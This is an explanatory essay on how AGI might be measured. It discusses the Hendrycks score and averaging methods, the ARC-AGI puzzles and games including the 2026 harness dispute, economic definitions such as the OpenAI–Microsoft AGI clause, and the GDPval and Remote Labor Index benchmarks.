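GPT-5's total is an arithmetic mean, which lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, reduces this effect. A system that scores 50% on each of two abilities has a mean of 50% by either method. One that scores 90% and 10% has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30%.

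With each domain expressed as a percentage of full marks, GPT-5's arithmetic mean is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57.

Its geometric mean is 0 because the scores are multiplied together and the one for memory storage is 0. Even if the other nine scores were all 100%, the geometric mean would still be 0, while the arithmetic mean would be 90%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress, because a system with no long-term memory is not general however good its mathematics is. He also considers the strictest averages too harsh, so he combines a whole family of them, from lenient to strict. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

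M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's overall measure is the average height of the curve as p goes from −1 to 1. A system with equal scores in every domain has a flat curve, so its overall measure equals its arithmetic mean. Very uneven scores make the curve drop steeply as p decreases, which lowers the overall measure.

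The table gives Fourati's results, which use 58% as GPT-5's arithmetic mean, one point above the published figure. The last column uses the same formula and GPT-5's published scores, but with memory storage raised from 0% to 30%, a change Fourati also tried.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 57 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0 | 16 | 54 |
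| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| **Overall measure** | **7** | **24** | **54** |

A modest ability to store memories would raise the arithmetic mean by three points but more than double Fourati's measure. He wants this effect because it draws attention to the worst gap. But the measure is most sensitive to scores near zero, which testers can measure least well, and the size of the jump depends on an arbitrary choice. Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula usable, which is why its geometric mean is 16% in the table and not 0. With a floor of 1%, which few tests could distinguish from zero, the geometric mean would be 39% and the overall measure about 36% instead of 24%.

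Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a hard set of language problems. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale and two close matches could easily be coincidence.

A stricter average makes sense only if every part is essential. Fourati also tried the geometric mean within each domain, and GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from about 60% to almost nothing, because it had full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm or judging music. Many people cannot keep time, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Losing the ability to form new memories is far more serious, so the stricter average is easier to defend across the ten domains than within them.

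Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main criticism, warning that their total score could mislead. They noted that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be badly impaired, and recommended publishing the whole profile with the total. This is a better solution than any choice of averaging formula would be, because the profile shows readers the zero directly.

### Whether human categories fit machines

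Factor analysis of people's abilities shows which ones vary together, but not whether machines' abilities group in the same way. GPT-5's profile suggests that they don't. Someone who could form no new memories would struggle to learn calculus, yet GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, because it learned its mathematics in training. Fourati supports the stricter average partly with evidence that weak working memory or slow processing limits people's reasoning. That argument is weaker for a system whose abilities can develop so separately.

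Another weakness of tests designed for people is that they take basic human abilities for granted, as the OECD's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* explains. A pupil who can say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts can surely also say whether it is possible to fold a watermelon, so examiners don't ask the second question. A program from the era of GPT-3, when the example was written, might answer the question about iron but have no idea about the watermelon. Language models have improved greatly since, but a good score is still weaker evidence of a machine's untested abilities than of a person's.

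The chapter also describes how a program can pass a test for the wrong reason. In one test, programs had to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Programs did well, but researchers found that they could often get the answer from the second sentence alone. The people who wrote the pairs had tended to produce contradictions by adding a word such as "not".

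Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their battery tests for things that exams for people leave out, such as common sense and a tendency to invent facts. They advise graders to reword the questions, and they usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions deal with shortcuts and contamination, but they don't establish that the ten domains are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities. Establishing that would require repeating the factor analysis on the scores of many AI systems.

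DeepMind's researchers are more cautious about the categories. Morris and colleagues wanted someone to check whether psychological tests were suitable for computers before including them in a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that machines will probably have abilities with no human equivalent. They also decided against scoring short-term and long-term memory separately, the division that produced GPT-5's zero, because both are mechanisms of the human brain. They would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so.

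### Weights and tools

The ten equal weights are a convention, and different ones would change the total. If the three memory domains counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics had the larger weights instead, it would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other schemes could be reasonable and say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth. The choice matters less than the range from 44% to 74% suggests, because it affects only how far a system seems to be from 100%. Reaching 100% takes full marks in every domain, whatever the weights.

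Rules about tools are a more serious problem, because they can determine whether a system counts as having an ability at all. A language model can make up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, and it can look up facts that it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as the missing abilities. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails in jobs that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also distinguish searching a database from remembering what happened and learning from it.

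This line is hard to draw consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which it can write out its reasoning before answering some questions. They do not call this a contortion, although it uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. Banning contortions can also hide much practical ability, as the effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows.

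Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and a test of the model alone would not show how the product performs. They acknowledge that a better harness then makes the same model count as more intelligent. Some tests also stop measuring what they were designed to measure, since a system that can search the internet during a history test is showing that it can search, not that it knows history. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

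With that rule, testers could check the claim about long jobs directly by giving a system and several people a project lasting a few weeks and letting all of them keep notes. If notes are as poor a substitute for memory as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the system will repeat old mistakes and fall behind. If it keeps up, the zero for storage reflects how the system works much more than what it can do.

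### Whether AGI has to score 100%

Few people would get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. A blind historian would lose most of the ten points for visual processing, and a graduate who had forgotten her calculus would lose some for mathematics, but both have general intelligence. An AI system could fall short in the same ways and still match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

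Hendrycks and colleagues reply that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, and that "well-educated" does not simply mean having a college degree. They also say they chose abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. But even if each ability is common among well-educated people, few of them may have every one, just as few people are above the median in ten faculties at once. The reply makes the pass mark clearer, but it also makes the reference human much less ordinary than the definition suggests.

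Lowering the pass mark for the total would not solve the problem, because a system could then pass with a score of zero for memory storage. A separate minimum for each domain would prevent that. Each minimum could be set at the level that, say, 19 out of 20 graduates reach, with some allowance for a disability such as blindness. Testers would first have to give the whole battery to a sample of graduates. Burnell and colleagues list the Hendrycks score among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%, or how far below that GPT-5's score of 57% was.

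## ARC-AGI: testing how fast a system learns something new

The Hendrycks score measures what a system can already do. François Chollet considers skill alone poor evidence of intelligence, since enough training data can produce it. His 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and included a set of puzzles to test for it. The puzzles became ARC-AGI-1, the first of three versions of the test. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the test, sums up his idea as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

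### Chollet's formula

The full formula is an average over many tasks. For a single task, without the weights and technical details, it comes to roughly

intelligence = (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system practised on, so a task just like the practice does not count. Prior knowledge is anything the system starts with that helps with the task, whether from evolution or its programmers. Experience is what the system takes in while learning.

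The formula gives different scores to Chen and colleagues' two chess masters, who reached the same level, one in ten years and the other in one year. If each began with knowledge worth one year of practice, the slower learner's denominator is 1 + 10 = 11 and the faster learner's is 1 + 1 = 2. The faster learner therefore scores 5.5 times as high for the same skill.

Nobody can apply the full formula exactly, because it measures difficulty and prior knowledge by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, and no general method exists for finding that program.

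*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Most people would call an elderly judge intelligent if she reasoned superbly about the law, even if she were slow to learn a new card game. The definition is still practical as a criterion for AGI, because nobody can list every task in advance and a system that learns new tasks quickly can cope with the ones its developers did not foresee. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

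### What a puzzle looks like

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The example below is invented, and uses letters for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
in        out         in        out         in        out
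. . . .   . . . .     R . . .   . . . .     . Y Y .   ?
R R . .   B B . .     . . . .   . . . .     . Y Y .
. . B .   . . . .     . B B .   . R R .     . . . .
. . . .   . . . .     . B . .   . R . .     G G . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be that red shapes turn blue and blue ones vanish, or that the upper shape survives. The second example rules out both, because its blue shape is the lower of the two, yet it survives and turns red. The rule that fits both examples is that the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which disappears. So in the test grid, the yellow square should turn green and the green pair should vanish.

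Real puzzles are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, but they need no more outside knowledge than this one. Chollet could not measure prior knowledge and experience, so he tried to make them the same for everyone. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves, and everyone sees the same few examples. If these controls work, differences in scores should reflect how efficiently people and machines learn.

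### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the human baseline as 97% and 98%, but these are the scores of only two people. The first public contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, the winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. This brute-force approach dominated for the next three years.

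Language models did worse. When Chollet announced o3's results in December 2024, he noted that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024, although developers had trained far larger models on far more data in between. Models had improved greatly at exams for people over the same period, which was good evidence that doing well on exams and working out a new rule are different abilities.

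OpenAI's o3 was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing power. ARC Prize (2025) later called ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark to pinpoint the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. The improvement was real, but OpenAI had trained the submitted version of o3 on part of the public puzzle set, so the model had already seen the format before the test.

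By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test was saturated.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules have more steps, interact with one another or give symbols a meaning that the solver has to infer. People take about 300 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people with no special training and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of all three versions, puts the success rate of individual participants at about 75%. The often-quoted human score of 100% is therefore the combined result of a group, and a typical member would score lower.

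Reasoning models' scores fell almost to zero on the new version, with o3 scoring 3% in May 2025. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% that November.

ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could produce a puzzle closely resembling almost any in the private test set, without anyone having seen that set. The model would then have an enormous amount of what Chollet's formula calls experience, which the score doesn't measure.

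As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet it correctly matched the numbers to ARC's colours, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Gemini had clearly trained on ARC material, though this does not prove that Google meant to raise the score. The public puzzles and their colour code are all over the web, and ARC Prize itself says the training may have been incidental.

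### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object she controls or how to win. Nothing moves until she acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

A player starting a game might press a key and see a small square slide to the left, which shows her which object she controls. Later the square touches a cross and changes colour, and it can then pass through a wall that had blocked it. She guesses that the colours have to match, tries this on the next wall and finishes the level. The next level adds a second cross and a wall that moves. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal is and plan a route to it. The first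 two versions of ARC-AGI did not test exploration or deciding on a goal.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize made the private ones harder and different in kind, so that practising on the public games would help less. Its designers also avoided numbers, letters and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers. They checked that a player pressing buttons at random would almost never complete a level beyond the first, which is a tutorial.

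Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered it only if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more finishers, but the minimum is low. If each person had only a 20% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten would finish it is

1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 ≈ 62%.

A game that four people in five fail could therefore easily have passed as "solvable by humans".

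### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with people playing for the first time. For each level, let h be the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a the number the system used. The level score is

(h / a)²,

with a small, capped bonus for needing fewer actions than people. Squaring makes waste expensive. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels the system doesn't complete score zero.

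Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions. A system completes the first four in 20, 40, 40 and 80 actions and never finishes the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **2.5** |

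The score for the game is 2.5/15, or about 17%, although the system finished four levels out of five.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would score only 4%. Opus's score therefore does not mean that it finished one level in 200. The launch models were still very poor at the games, but the headline comparison of "under 1%" with 100% for people exaggerates the gap.

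The human baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so 100% represents a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses records of the human tests to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The harness dispute

A language model can play these games only through a harness, which is software that passes it each grid and submits its moves. People disagree about what else the harness should do.

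ARC Prize began with a minimal harness that was the same for every company. It had asked researchers to build more elaborate harnesses using three of the public games, then tried these on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who write the harnesses, and that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding".

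In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the minimal harness was a handicap. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning after the move. The model then had to reconstruct its plan from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material so that the model doesn't lose it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard approach without provider-specific settings.

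OpenAI had the better argument about what its model could do. The two settings contain no information about any game, and OpenAI's customers use them for ordinary work. The Duke harness, by contrast, may have failed to transfer because its designers had particular games in mind.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a purpose-built harness that had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. That figure is inflated because the researchers reran, at a higher setting, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize leaves all public-game scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

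When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize reported results for both arrangements. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the "standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard-harness figures for the two November models in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

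| Model | Released | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

The choice of harness changes which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard harness but trails it by about two when each model's highest score is compared.

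The 99.9% is the score of the whole system. People usually describe the 62.7% as the score of GPT-6 Astra itself, which is only partly right because the notes that the standard harness carries forward are also outside the model. The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it has to put everything worth remembering into those notes. On that harness, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, falling to 17.5% on the "low" setting. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting at "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above the best result on the standard harness. At "none" there was so little private reasoning to preserve that much of the adapter's benefit may have come from the better record of earlier moves.

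The adapter is the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers remembered what they were thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models because it is the same for all of them, though it penalises models trained to rely on retained reasoning. It is never fair to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW admits that its own coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The rise on the standard harness alone was still remarkable, from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

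With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best models tend either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as people do, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even on games it eventually solved. Astra kept track of games in its own dense shorthand, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

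### What a high score is evidence of

Counting actions captures only part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience within the game, but not the vast knowledge a model brings from training. It also leaves out thinking, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, far more than the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they attempted.

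The same paper argues that how well systems do depends on perception, not planning. People look at a picture, while a model typically gets thousands of numbers and has to discover that some of them form a shape. If the paper is right, a low score might reflect poor perception rather than poor learning. ARC Prize replies that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game with the numbers in the same format, so perception could not have been what was stopping it. That answers the objection for that game, but perception could still be the obstacle in the game where the Duke harness made no difference.

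A broader criticism is that grid puzzles and small games are a narrow sample of what people learn. Learning to calm an angry customer or run a kitchen involves other people, unclear goals and feedback that may arrive weeks later. ARC Prize concedes that the games, which have fixed rules and definite endings, do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

A high ARC-AGI score would be a badly calibrated criterion for AGI, because a program built for one format can reach it. Entrants in ARC-AGI's own contests build systems specifically for the test, and the winners have to run offline, without the big companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner, and Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Tufa's score is higher than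 GPT-6 Astra's on the standard harness, though on a different set of private games, but nobody suggests that Tufa's entry is closer to AGI than Astra.

The score is better evidence when the system is a general-purpose model that nobody prepared for the test, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. The public games had been available for more than five months when OpenAI released Astra, and a developer could have generated thousands of similar ones to train on. ARC Prize made its private games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such training.

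The remaining criticism is about how ARC Prize chooses its tasks. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, then looks for new ones when AI catches up. An exam made up only of questions that one pupil got wrong last term would make her look far behind the class, even if she were ahead in everything else, though it would still help show what she needs to learn. Similarly, a low score on a new version of ARC-AGI identifies a real weakness but is weak evidence of how far AI is from people overall.

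A low ARC-AGI score is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that the existence of such easy but unsolved problems, and slow or no progress on them, were strong evidence against AGI arriving very soon. The post was right that o3 lacked an ability most people have. But progress on ARC-AGI-2 turned out to be very fast, so the part of the argument that relied on slow progress no longer holds.

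Chollet based a criterion on the same idea when he announced o3's score, writing that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This resembles Shane Legg's proposal to have teams search for a system's weak points. It also addresses the narrowness of any single version of ARC-AGI, since the next set of tasks could be about anything. Such tasks have become harder to find. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months before Astra did so with the adapter. But failing to find such tasks is strong evidence only if the search was thorough, and ARC Prize has so far searched mainly among puzzles on grids.

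ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but repeated its warning that saturating ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI. It does believe that a future AGI should at least be able to solve the games on the standard harness. That is a strict minimum, given that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the easier public games. No model had met it by early December 2026, when the best score was Fable 5.2's 79%.

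ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and then uses them to improve itself further. All three versions of ARC-AGI follow the rule that tasks should be easy for ordinary people. A test of innovation or self-improvement would have to drop that rule, because most people never invent anything important and none can redesign their own brains.

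## Economic criteria: jobs, paid work and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

Another way to recognise AGI is to see whether a machine can do the work people do for a living. Most jobs lack the fixed rules and definite endings of ARC Prize's games. Testers don't have to invent the tasks, and employers and customers already have standards for judging the results.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home. The test comes from Steve Wozniak's prediction in PC World in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). The robot has to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee machine, work out what its buttons do and locate the coffee. A chatbot could describe every step but be unable to carry out any of them, so the test covers perception, handling objects and coping with a place the developers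 have never seen, which a conversation would not. But it is a single task, and a robot that had practised in thousands of kitchens might pass and still be as narrow as AlphaGo.

Goertzel's "robot college student test", from 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. Unlike a test of conversation, it requires the robot to learn new material over years, from other people and alongside them. A language model that passes a university exam has not met this standard, because it may have learned the material before the course began. The test is too strict as a criterion, since most American adults have no degree. It is also too lenient, because a robot could graduate in mathematics and be hopeless at everything else.

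Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the broadest of these tests in 2005. To pass his "employment test", machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson presented it alongside the Turing test in his lecture slides. His sample jobs included financial examiner, receptionist, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so conversational ability alone would not be enough to pass.

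However, the fraction on its own is a poor guide to generality. A thousand specialised machines could do a thousand jobs without any of them being intelligent in a broad sense. Nilsson saw this, and argued for building one general-purpose system that people could teach to do any job. With that condition, his test covers a single system's ability to learn as well as the amount of work machines can do.

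### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every phrase in this definition is open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system works for an hour without help or that it runs a department for a year. It is unclear whether a system is autonomous if a person checks everything before it goes out. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that writes slightly worse reports, but faster and for a hundredth of the price, outperforms people on speed and cost but not on quality. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each job. The plural "systems" could include the collection of specialised machines that Nilsson wanted to exclude.

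Whether an AI system outperforms people at "most" work depends on whether one counts workers or the value of their work, measured here by wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do manual work for $30,000 a year and 40 do office work for $80,000. A system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers outperforms 40% of the workforce. But the office workers earn $3.2 million of the $5 million total, so the system outperforms people at 64% of the work by value.

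The value of work also changes once a machine can do it. If competition from the AI system halves office pay to $40,000, office work falls to 47% of the total, so the same system no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. To avoid this, a tester has to fix the list of jobs and their values at a stated date.

Valuing work as of an old date also causes problems. In 1800 roughly three-quarters of American workers were on farms, and machines now do most of that work. If work were valued as it was in 1800, tractors and combine harvesters would come close to meeting the "most" part of the definition, although each does only a narrow range of tasks. The autonomy requirement would exclude them only as long as they needed drivers.

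The charter doesn't specify whether unpaid work counts as economically valuable. An example is looking after one's own children, which is paid work when done for a neighbour.

### The AGI clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. OpenAI said that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The exclusion was meant to stop a commercial partner from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone's benefit.

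The arrangement let OpenAI's board decide a question in which the company had a stake. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor, which therefore had a strong reason to dispute such a declaration.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum that its earliest investors were entitled to. Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported threshold depended on what a system was capable of earning, which somebody would have had to predict. Profit is also an odd proxy for general intelligence, since Apple makes about $100 billion a year largely by selling phones.

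The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on that verdict and would last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. According to Lockwood's summary of the terms, its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service would still end when the panel verified AGI.

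On 27 February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition and the process were "unchanged", but they abandoned both two months later. Under the terms of 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause. The Decoder reported that both companies expected the new terms to bring more clarity and predictability.

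A building contract can run into the same problem. If the last payment is due when the house is "comfortable", the builder and the owner will disagree about when it is due. They can name an inspector to decide, but the inspector still needs a definition of "comfortable". OpenAI and Microsoft never published the definition of AGI that their panel was to apply. The builder and the owner can also agree on a fixed payment date, such as 1 June, which ends the disagreement because the payment no longer depends on the state of the house.

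When money depends on a criterion, the people who apply it should have nothing to gain from the answer, and outsiders should be able to check the threshold. The contract should also state what happens if nobody ever declares AGI, as the October terms did by ending the research rights in 2030 at the latest. The $100 billion figure was easy to check but didn't measure intelligence. The panel could have considered intelligence directly, though it had no public standard to apply. OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody knows whether the panel could have settled a real dispute.

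### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test that tries to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. It covers nine sectors that each contribute a large share of US GDP, and 44 occupations within them that people do mostly on a computer and that account for a lot of pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A task can come with dozens of reference files, and the answer may have to be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a video.

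Another expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The main result is how often the expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied nearly half the time and GPT-5 about 40% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Those figures don't show that GPT-5.4 can do 83% of the jobs, or even 83% of any one job. Each task comes with its instructions and files already assembled, which is often much of the work in an office. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that the test leaves out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building a client's trust over time. OpenAI also acknowledges that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written ...".

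*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects instead. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 kinds of work including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person almost 29 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

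In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 did at least as well as a professional about 40% of the time on one test of paid work and less than 2% of the time on the other. Longer projects and different kinds of work partly explain the gap, since GPT-5 was much better at documents than at animation. Many of the freelance deliverables were incomplete or clearly below a professional standard. The 2.5% result is now more than a year old, a long time in this field, but the test was not unusually harsh. *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that agents still rarely met professional standards in June 2026 on a newer benchmark from Scale AI.

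Raising the standard can also change the result on the same tasks. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant useful without edits. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 ("superior") was never above 50% at any task length.

The choice of occupations also matters. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against choosing jobs by their share of GDP because they expect AI companies to earn most of their early revenue in a few fields where the best models are worth the cost. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. This selection of fields is sensible for an investor, but AGI is supposed to be general, and the benchmark can't show whether a system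 could do the ordinary office work it omits.

### METR's time horizons

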